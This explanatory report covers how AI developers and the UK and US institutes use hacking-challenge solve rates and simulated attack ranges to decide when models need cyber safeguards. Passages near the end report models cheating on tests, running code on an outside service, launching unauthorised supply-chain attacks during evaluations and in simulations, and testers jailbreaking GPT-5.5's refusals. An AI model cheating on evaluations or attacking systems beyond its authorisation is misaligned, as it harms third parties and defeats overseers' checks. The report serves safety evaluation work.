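These release safeguards apply only when people outside Google get access. Google can keep developing a model at the cyber CCL and using it internally without them. OpenAI, by contrast, requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical. Google may also accept more risk if another company's public model is equally capable and poorly protected, reasoning that its own release would add little danger.

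### Choosing challenges by what an attack costs

A solve rate is weak evidence of uplift unless the challenges cover work that attackers find difficult. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes a method developed at Google DeepMind for choosing such challenges. The method draws on the economics of cybercrime, in which some stages of an attack take so much time or expertise that few people can attempt it. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take experts months. A model that made this easy could put advanced attacks within reach of many more people, while a model that sped up an already easy stage would change much less.

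They used a standard description of an attack, which has seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about the target.
2. Weaponization: the attacker prepares the malicious software or other tools.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets these to the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: the attacker uses a flaw to break in.
5. Installation: the attacker sets up lasting access.
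6. Command and control: the attacker directs the captured machines remotely.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the attack was for, such as stealing or encrypting files.

To find out what real attackers do at each stage of an attack, Google DeepMind's researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with Google's records of other incidents. They chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They compared this collection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, because tracking the cost of the same attacks over time would show whether AI was making them cheaper.

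They then looked for the bottlenecks, the stages attackers found hardest, by studying detailed timelines of real breaches and asking experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. Finally, they matched the bottlenecks with 50 challenges from Pattern Labs, the security company now called Irregular. The challenges were private, so their solutions were unlikely to have leaked into training data.

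The first model they tested this way, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both trivial challenges, which checked only whether it could follow instructions, as well as 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It could use up to 30 commands per challenge. It often got command syntax wrong or kept trying small variations of an approach that was not working. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

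Success rates by skill were less predictable. The model succeeded 40% of the time on operational security (staying hidden), 30% on developing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and only 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities, the skill that CTF challenges most often test. A conventional CTF set could therefore have missed the area where the model did best. But Rodriguez and colleagues suggested that the operational security challenges may have been easier for the model because they needed fewer long sequences of exact commands. If so, the 40% rate reflects the design of those challenges more than the danger the model poses.

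The method gives better reasons for including each challenge than a general difficulty label does, but someone still has to estimate how much solving the challenge lowers the cost of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed a "cost differential score" that would account for how long the model needed, how reliably it succeeded, how much skill its user required and how easily it could repeat the attack on other targets. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, though, they mainly reported success rates and a chart of the stages where costs might fall. They also acknowledged that any estimate of a stage's cost is partly subjective.

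### Why Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the critical level

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company made that conversion. Google studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. For each attack, it asked one or two experts to estimate the cost of every stage and how much of the work AI might foreseeably automate. It used these estimates to interpret its test results. That is a small number of experts for such uncertain judgments, and others might have given quite different figures.

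Google called its set of 50 challenges the "key skills" benchmark and focused on the 12 hard ones, which it considered suitable for experienced professionals. It had previously used other CTF sets too, which, according to the Future of Life Institute, ranged from undergraduate exercises to professional challenges from Hack The Box, a hacking practice platform. By November 2025, Google had retired these other sets because they added little to what it learned from the key skills benchmark.

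The model could run commands and Python scripts and search the web. Google gave it between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, depending on the model and the difficulty, and counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. With more than 12 attempts, this rule is more generous than OpenAI's pass@12. It is suitable for early warning because Google wants to notice an ability even if the model rarely shows it. As with pass@12, a high score does not show that the model is reliable.

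Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold, but Google concluded after further analysis that they had not reached the critical capability level (CCL). If the solve rate alone triggered the alert, a model could reach the threshold while failing half of the hard challenges.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges. In two of those, it found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google's experts read the transcripts and decided that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved them as intended. As a precaution, they counted both as solved. Without those two, the score would have been 9 out of 12, still well above Gemini 2.5's.

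Google had expected its challenges to become too easy and had already commissioned harder ones. Each original challenge tested a single difficult task, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. The new set had 13 simulated attacks, which the model had to carry out from beginning to end. In one attack, it might have to scout the target, break in, map the internal network and then exploit a second flaw to get further. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13.

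Google used this preliminary result to confirm that the model was below the CCL. Outside testers found that the model worked faster than people on some well-defined tasks but still struggled with hard ones. Google's cybersecurity team thought this agreed with its own tests. The company kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution because the model had crossed the alert threshold.

The 13 failures are good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not run an attack alone, but they are weaker evidence for this conclusion, because the CCL concerns uplift and a human attacker could supply the steps that the model gets wrong. Google wrote that even partial automation of the key skills could make sophisticated attacks cheaper, and Gemini 3 Pro had just solved nearly all the hard challenges for those skills.

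The number of simulated attacks, 13, is also small. If they were a random sample, a model able to complete one in five such attacks would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time. Google could have given more reassurance by reporting how far the model got in each attack, since a model that fails at the last step is much closer to succeeding than one that fails at the first.

Google also has a category for doubtful cases. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it says so and adds safeguards. It initially put Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in this category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, then decided after more analysis that the model had not reached the CCL. Google was confident enough to rule out the cyber CCL for Gemini 3 Pro, so it did not put that result in this category.

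The next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, according to Google's model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' policy documents.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google was less confident about Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the cyber threat models, the assessment against the CCL, elicitation and independent testing. In the report's summary, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google wrote that it could not rule out "the unmitigated model approaching" the cyber CCL. "Unmitigated" means without safeguards.

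This wording is ambiguous. Any model that reaches the alert threshold might be approaching the CCL, so Google could have said the same about Gemini 3 Pro. But Google also uses "cannot rule out" for models that may already have reached a CCL. Mowshowitz took the finding to mean that Argon had potentially crossed important thresholds, and complained that the report gave no way to interpret many of its scores.

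Google varied the safeguards on Gemini 4 Argon by user, so it did not have to choose between releasing the model to everyone and withholding it completely. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026), Google first gave the model to trusted cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. These defenders and Google's own teams would get a version without cyber guardrails. Paying customers would get access later, after Google had strengthened the safeguards against misuse.

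By then Google also had evidence from real software. It reported that Argon had found a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, that exposed sensitive personal information in a program used by hospitals worldwide. Finding this flaw is closer than solving a CTF challenge to the ability that worries Google, because nobody had planted it. But finding a flaw is only one part of an attack, and a single success does not show how often the model failed elsewhere.

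### Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The version that applied in January 2026 listed cyber operations among the capabilities that Anthropic would investigate and that might require stronger safeguards. It set fixed safeguards for chemical and biological weapons but not for cyber operations, and no CTF score triggered safeguards automatically.

Anthropic has still used CTF results. The Frontier Model Forum lists three public benchmarks that the company cites in this area: Cybench, a set of 40 CTF challenges; CyberGym, which tests models on known flaws in real software; and SWE-bench Verified, a general test of software engineering. Pattern Labs, which supplied Google's challenges, also tested Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic in 2025.

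Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that, in the Pattern Labs results, Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at changing course when an approach was not working. It was also better at finding vulnerabilities and carrying out attacks with several steps, but it had trouble sticking to a long plan when something unexpected got in the way.

These observations are more informative than a percentage for imagining a real intrusion, where unexpected obstacles are normal. But when a developer relies on them, nobody outside the company can tell in advance how much improvement would lead to stronger safeguards. With a preset cutoff, even a secret one, the developer at least has to justify internally why it is ignoring a score above the cutoff.

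Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* reports that Anthropic later restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a group of trusted organisations. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* compares this with Google's caution over Argon, whose cyber abilities Google did not want to fall into the wrong hands. It adds that the rollout of the Mythos models became a point of contention with the US government, amid fears that military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse them. Both articles attribute the restrictions to the risk of misuse, and neither mentions a solve rate.

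According to the frontierrisk newsletter, Anthropic has since committed to publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, and to seeking external review of them under certain conditions. The newsletter expresses hope that Google will make a similar commitment.

### Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite

Amazon's most detailed account of a cyber decision is *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), which describes a two-stage assessment of Nova 2.0 Lite, a reasoning model. Automated benchmarks first gave a general idea of the model's skills, and expert testers then used it in more realistic environments.

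The model scored above 85% on two tests of general security knowledge. On Cybench, it beat an earlier Amazon model, Nova 1.0 Pro, by 7.5%. If this means percentage points, the difference is three challenges out of 40. Most of the improvement came on "easy" and "very easy" challenges. Krishna and colleagues call the improvement an "uplift", but they are comparing two models, which doesn't directly measure how much the model would help an attacker.

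They also read the model's attempts to see what it could and could not do. In one cryptography challenge, the designers had misused RSA, a common encryption method. RSA normally uses a large number that is the product of two secret primes, and an attacker needs those primes to calculate the private key. In this challenge, the number was itself a prime, which made the key easy to calculate because subtracting one from the number gives the value that the secret primes normally protect. Nova identified the mistake immediately and decrypted the flag.

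The model did worse when it had to turn what it had found into an attack. In a binary exploitation challenge, it found that the program handled user input unsafely and worked out which value in memory it needed to change, but failed to write a working exploit. In several other challenges, it either succeeded only after the testers guided it through the steps, or it answered some of the intermediate questions without reaching the flag.

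Krishna and colleagues interpreted this pattern generously, writing that the model's abilities "naturally align with legitimate security education" and describing some of its failures as responsible behaviour. But a failure to write an exploit is evidence of low capability only if Nova was unable to write it. If Nova was declining to, the test underestimated its capability, and an attacker who found a way around its refusals might get much more out of it. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by testing versions of its models that almost never refuse.

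In the second stage, the testers connected Nova to Hack The Box environments, which included company-style networks, cloud systems and private challenges with no published solutions. They first let it work alone, then gave it more context where it failed, and finally worked with it interactively. In a separate setup, they tested whether it could write malware that evaded modern defences.

The interactive tests come closer to measuring uplift than an ordinary CTF run does, because a person works with the model. Krishna and colleagues found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security testing, which they describe as within 10% of a human baseline. They concluded that the model had not crossed Amazon's threshold. They did not set a numerical cutoff, so this conclusion rested on the evaluators' judgment.

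Krishna and colleagues also describe the threshold inconsistently. They first define it as enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit valuable flaws, but later conclude that the model would not give enough help to "moderately skilled" people, which is the description Amazon's framework uses. The two groups need different kinds of help, and a model could be useless to a beginner but save a trained student weeks of work.

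Amazon evaluated the risk from weapons of mass destruction more thoroughly than cyber risk. An outside company, Nemesys Insights, ran a study with nearly 800 participants to measure how much Nova helped people plan attacks. The study found a meaningful improvement in the radiological part, and Amazon strengthened its filters even though the model remained below the overall threshold. Krishna and colleagues name independent reviewers for this area and for automated AI research, but none for cyber.

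Amazon's earlier decision on Nova Premier, in 2025, had a more basic problem. The company's cybersecurity teams tried to get the model to write evasive malware and find unknown flaws in open-source code. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that the model deflected these requests or content filters stopped them, and that the teams judged the model to meet Amazon's safety requirements. Working safeguards are a good reason to release a model but weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability, because attackers may find a way past them.

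### How the decision rules compare

Developers can use the same benchmark to make very different decisions. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Amazon, Anthropic and Meta all cite Cybench, but warns that developers elicit their models' abilities in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. Developers also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI and Google add safeguards when they cannot rule out a dangerous level of capability. Krishna and colleagues report only that Nova did not cross Amazon's threshold, and do not describe what Amazon would do if the evidence were inconclusive.

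Expert judgment matters in every case. Mowshowitz sees a general trend towards such holistic assessments and has found the three major developers' practical decisions reasonable so far. He argues that these assessments work if a company has a strong safety culture but fail completely if its leaders only want to look safe. Who makes the judgment therefore matters to outsiders. Google's cybersecurity experts decide whether a model has reached the CCL, but as the frontierrisk newsletter points out, the framework does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

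| Developer | Main tests | Cutoff | What a crossing triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Professional CTFs, CVE-Bench and the Cyber Range | A canary threshold for each test, with no published figure for CTFs | High safeguards, if the model passes all three and OpenAI cannot rule High out | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | 12 hard key skills challenges and 13 simulated attacks | An alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 reached while solving 6 of the 12 | At the alert threshold, closer assessment and a response plan; at the CCL, release safeguards, a safety case and tighter security | Cybersecurity experts judge the CCL, and an unnamed governance body approves the release |
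| Anthropic | Cybench, CyberGym and Pattern Labs' challenges | No fixed cyber score as of January 2026 | Investigation, and possibly stronger safeguards | Anthropic, with external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions |
| Amazon | Cybench and Hack The Box environments | No numerical cutoff | Amazon treats the threshold as a limit on release | Amazon's evaluators, including its internal cybersecurity teams for Nova Premier |

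## What do government testers do with solve rates?

Government testers use solve rates to measure what a model can do and how fast models are improving. They leave developers to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes scores with a written judgment, but gives no rating like OpenAI's "High". Its American counterpart mostly compares models with one another. A June 2026 US presidential order did call for a government threshold to determine which models officials want to see before release, but the benchmarking behind it is classified.

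### How the UK institute sorts and scores its tasks

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its main test is a suite of CTF-format tasks, which it calls narrow cyber tasks because each covers a specific skill in a self-contained setting. The suite had 95 tasks in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and 96 by July. AISI built the harder tasks with two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. These tasks involve reverse engineering, writing exploits for memory flaws, attacking cryptography and unpacking disguised malware.

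AISI sorts the tasks into four tiers by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. The table gives each tier's definition from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and the number of tasks from that tier in a 70-task subset that AISI uses for comparisons with older models.

| Tier | Who could typically solve the tasks | Tasks in the subset |
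|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little cybersecurity experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with roughly 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

Years of experience are easier to picture than OpenAI's "professional" label, but AISI has not always described its tiers the same way. A summary in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* put apprentice level at less than one year of experience.

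A model attempts each task several times, and AISI averages its success over all the attempts, so a model that solves a task on two of five attempts scores 40% for that task. OpenAI's pass@k rule counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a model it released in April 2026, gives AISI's Expert-tier result both ways. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 66.7% of its attempts, but solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five tries. An AISI average therefore can't be directly compared with OpenAI's professional-tier scores, even if the tasks were equally hard.

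### The Expert-tier results

No model could complete an Expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time a year later. The Decoder's account of AISI's GPT-5.5 tests gives 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 71.4% for GPT-5.5.

Published sources give three different average solve rates for GPT-5.5 on the Expert tier: 66.7% in OpenAI's launch card, 71.4% in The Decoder, and 85.0% in OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.6. The figures may differ because AISI repeated the runs, tested another version of the model, or changed the tasks.

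Most of the percentages fit a set of 21 tasks with five attempts at each, or 105 attempts. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 attempts (71.4%) and Mythos Preview in 72 (68.6%), a difference of three attempts. GPT-5.6's 85.0% doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 105 but would fit a set of 20 tasks, so AISI had probably changed the set by the time it tested that model.

AISI treated the difference between GPT-5.5's and Mythos Preview's solve rates as within the margin of error. For GPT-5.5's 66.7%, that margin was 15.9 percentage points either way, or from about 51% to 83%. If a developer had adopted AISI's Expert tier as its own test, with a cutoff of 70%, GPT-5.5 would have scored below the cutoff in one document and above it in two others.

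The newest Expert-tier result is for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, which scored 95.0%, with a margin of 9.8 points.

### The trend, and how much of it depends on the budget

In late 2023, models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at Apprentice tasks. By 2025, the best models averaged 50%. According to The Decoder, every leading model has fully solved the basic tasks since at least February 2026.

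A solve rate stops being informative once models solve everything, so AISI also converts its results into a time horizon. It first estimates how long each task would take a human expert. For more than a third of the tasks it timed real people, and for the rest it relies on experts' guesses. It then estimates how long a task can be before a model's chance of success drops below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, the time horizon was 16 minutes.

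In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the suite has few long tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI can say that the model's horizon is long but would need harder tasks to measure it.

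The horizon also depends on how much computing a model may use. AISI caps this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For its trend estimates, it limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that old and new models would be comparable, but it allows 50 million in its main tests of the Practitioner and Expert tiers. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the cyber tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

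Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens, so progress over the previous year looked about 60% steeper with the larger budget. AISI concludes that testers should publish a curve of score against token budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. A model that stays under a cutoff at 2.5 million tokens may pass it at 50 million, and a well-funded attacker can pay for the larger budget.

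### Why AISI added attack simulations

AISI thinks even its Expert tasks test only isolated skills. A real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines and can take experts days or weeks, so AISI, like OpenAI, also built cyber ranges.

The Last Ones, the best known of these, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The model starts inside the network without any passwords and has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps. No model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens, and AISI normally allows 100 million.

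The table sets the range results beside the Expert-tier scores. Where published figures for a model differ, it gives all of them.

| Model | Expert tasks, average success | The Last Ones, attempts completed | Average steps reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 73% or 68.6% | 3 of 10 | 22 |
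| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.7%, 71.4% or 85.0% | 1, 2 or 3 of 10 | About 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 7 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 1 of 10 | 17 |

The two tests broadly agree on which models are strongest, but ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. A model with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. A result for one version of a model may also soon be out of date. AISI tested the newer version of Mythos Preview only weeks after the first, and it completed twice as many attempts.

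GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 in all four tiers of the narrow tasks, so someone who had seen only the CTF scores would have expected the two models to get equally far on a range. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a hacking skill it needed at that point or lost track of a long task.

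AISI has two other ranges. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network before it reached the industrial equipment, so its failure revealed little about its skill with such equipment. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Doing Life has 23 steps and somewhat better protection, including antivirus software on every machine. GPT-5.6 Sol reached step 21 in 3 of 10 attempts but never finished.

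No one defends these networks, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI is now building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions, partly because undefended ranges will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

### Capability findings without risk levels

AISI turns its scores into a short description of what a model could do to a real target. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, it judged that the model could attack at least small company networks with weak security if someone had already given it access and told it to attack. It would not say whether Mythos Preview could get through a well-defended system. AISI has no scale of cyber risk levels, sets no score at which a developer should add safeguards, and says that its trend results do not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

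AISI sometimes measures models against developers' own thresholds. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions such work in chemistry and biology, but its cyber section describes only performance. AISI uses the cyber results to help government officials prepare, and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber defence.

Developers take part voluntarily and use the findings as outside evidence. OpenAI gave AISI early access to GPT-5.5, both in the form intended for release and in a version that refused fewer hacking requests. AISI did similar early testing of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published the results in both models' system cards but did not tie a threshold to them. In the GPT-5.6 card, it tied its High threshold to its own CTF set and CVE-Bench, and its Critical threshold to an internal test on widely used software. It listed AISI's scores under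 external evaluations and assigned the rating itself.

AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 performed better on Expert tasks, yet Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 into ChatGPT. The Decoder suggested that Anthropic might have been overly cautious or short of computing power. Safeguards also complicate the comparison. AISI's testers spent six hours developing a jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals) that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

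AISI has also become more interested in how models get their results. Pass rates are the main statistic in its pre-release testing, but its paper *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that two models with similar pass rates can differ in how often they take disruptive actions or misreport their progress. In AISI's cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. On one task that had no solution, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service and triggered a security alert.

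In a later, more serious incident, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. This included an attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a software supply chain. AISI disclosed the incident and later investigated it. On 28 September 2026, AISI published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These simulations tested whether a model would attack without being asked. CTF solve rates don't measure this, because CTF challenges ask the model to attack.

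### The American institute

AISI's counterpart in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as a safety institute under President Biden, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows that it had a new name by November 2026. The center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads the government's unclassified tests of AI abilities that might threaten national security, including hacking.

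CAISI has published less about CTF results than AISI has. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, CAISI found that it did better than earlier GPT models on a set of CTF challenges and on a test of finding vulnerabilities. OpenAI's account of this work doesn't include the name of the CTF set or the score. CAISI's experts also tested the model by hand and saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex in finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets. The automated tests and the expert testing suggested somewhat different sizes of advance, but outsiders can't tell how different without the CTF scores.

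CAISI has said more about Chinese models. In July 2026, it and the British institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies on The Last Ones and ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%, but never managed to run its own code. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

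CAISI uses a method inspired by item response theory to compare models that have taken different tests. Exam designers use this theory to estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of each question together. A model gains more from solving a task that most models fail than from solving an easy one. On CAISI's scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model has a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1), the stronger one has about a 91% chance (10 to 1). If the weaker model has a 10% chance, the stronger one has about a 53% chance.

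This method ranks models more fairly than averaging raw solve rates from tests of unequal difficulty, but it needs enough tests. CAISI estimated Kimi K3's position from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

CAISI and AISI jointly found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the leading American models. CAISI (2026) placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability. AISI, looking only at narrow cyber tasks, put the gap at five months. A gap in months helps officials judge how long defenders have before others can match today's best models, but it does not establish whether a model is dangerous, because a model well behind the leaders can still do harm. Kimi K3, for example, completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, which the two institutes took as a sign that it could attack small,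 weakly defended networks by itself.

### Review before release in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the government a more direct use for cyber test results. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, in consultation with other officials, to set up two things within 60 days: a classified benchmarking process to identify "covered frontier models", and a voluntary programme through which developers can work with the government before release. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reports that developers may submit their models up to 30 days before wider release.

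Agencies also use the benchmarking process to set the threshold for calling a model "covered", as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) explains. They had until 1 August to do so. TechTarget (2026) expected the definition to focus on models that can find and exploit flaws on their own, such as Claude Mythos. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), thought the agencies might build on CAISI's existing tests.

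No score that triggers review has been made public, and because the process is classified, none may ever be. Secrecy keeps developers from training a model to score just below the threshold, and it makes the tasks less likely to leak into training data. But it also keeps outsiders from checking whether officials apply the threshold consistently, or whether CTF challenges play any part in it.

The order does not require a licence or permission to release a model. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Participation may be less voluntary for developers that sell to the government or are bidding for its contracts. TechTarget points out that nobody yet knows how the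 programme will work for them.

OpenAI followed soon afterwards with GPT-5.6, starting with a limited preview, reportedly at the government's request. It continued to test the model's safeguards during the preview. OpenAI also argued for broad access because, in its tests, GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so defenders could use it to strengthen their systems first. A CTF solve rate could not settle that argument, because a model gets the flag only if it both finds and exploits the flaw, and gets no credit for fixing it.

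### Measurable tiers under the European code

The European Union lets developers choose their own thresholds, but sets conditions. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must define risk tiers for several severe risks, including cyber offence. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, though developers may add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must lie above what the model has reached. Developers must also justify how they use the tiers to decide that a risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation.

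A solve rate easily meets some of these conditions, since it is measurable and concerns capability. For example, a developer could define a tier as an average of 80% on a fixed set of Expert tasks, with five attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt. The definition would have to include all of those details, because otherwise the developer could move a model to a different tier by changing the number of attempts or tokens.

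Justifying the tier would be much harder. The developer would need a reason to think the risk is acceptable at 79% but not at 80%, and neither AISI nor CAISI has published evidence that ties a score to an amount of harm. The tier could also quickly become useless. GPT-5.6 Sol already scores 95% on AISI's Expert tasks, which leaves almost no room on that test for a tier that the best models have not reached.

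A developer could instead describe the tier in words, as existing frameworks do, and specify which test results would count as reaching it. A cyber range with active defenders would probably suit this better than a CTF set, because completing an attack there is measurable and fairly close to the event the tier describes.

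## Where is the cutoff placed, and why there?

Developers mostly set their cutoffs low. A model that stays below a low cutoff probably lacks the dangerous capability, and one that reaches it gets a closer look or precautionary safeguards. Deciding how low to set the cutoff is harder. Developers can compare a model with human hackers, study past attacks, ask experts, look at other models, or leave a margin for future progress. These methods help, but developers still have to choose the number, and OpenAI and Google have not publicly explained how they chose theirs.

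### Two uses of a cutoff

A single cutoff can't work well both for ruling out a capability and for showing that a model has it. To rule the capability out, a developer needs a cutoff low enough that nearly every model with the capability would reach it, but showing that a model has it takes a cutoff high enough that few models without it would.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees a 20% chance, before testing, that its new model has the capability in question. It could use either of two cutoffs:

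| | Low cutoff | High cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| How often a model with the capability reaches it | 95% | 70% |
| How often a model without the capability reaches it | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that a model has the capability if it reaches the cutoff | 37% | 64% |
| Chance that a model has the capability if it falls short | 2% | 8% |

The last two rows follow from the first two and the 20% starting estimate. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability. With the low cutoff, 190 of those 200 would reach it, and so would 320 of the other 800. So 190 of the 510 models that reach the low cutoff (37%) would have the capability, compared with 10 of the 490 that fall short (2%). With the high cutoff, 140 of the 220 models that reach it (64%) would have the capability, compared with 60 of the 780 that fall short (8%).

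The low cutoff is good for ruling out the capability, but it raises many false alarms that need further testing. A model flagged at the high cutoff is more likely to have the capability, but more than a third of the models flagged there don't, and the cutoff misses 60 of the 200 that do.

Which mistake matters more depends on how the developer will respond to the result. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the developer should add safeguards whenever the chance of the capability exceeds 5%. Only falling short of the low cutoff puts the chance safely under that limit. A more drastic response might call for stronger evidence, and so a high cutoff. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a Critical cyber rating halts further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But missing a Critical model would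 also do more harm.

If both cutoffs apply to the same test, 290 of the 1,000 models score between them, and 50 of those (17%) have the capability. This is close to the original 20%, so the developer learns almost nothing from a score in this range. For these models, the developer needs other evidence, such as a cyber range or an expert investigation.

The low cutoff clears models reliably only if capable models reach it 95% of the time. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies a premise behind many such safety arguments, that if a model does not show a capability in testing, it probably can't do harm with it. Poor elicitation undermines this premise. If it lowered the share of capable models that reach the low cutoff from 95% to 70%, 11% of the models that fell short of it would have the capability.

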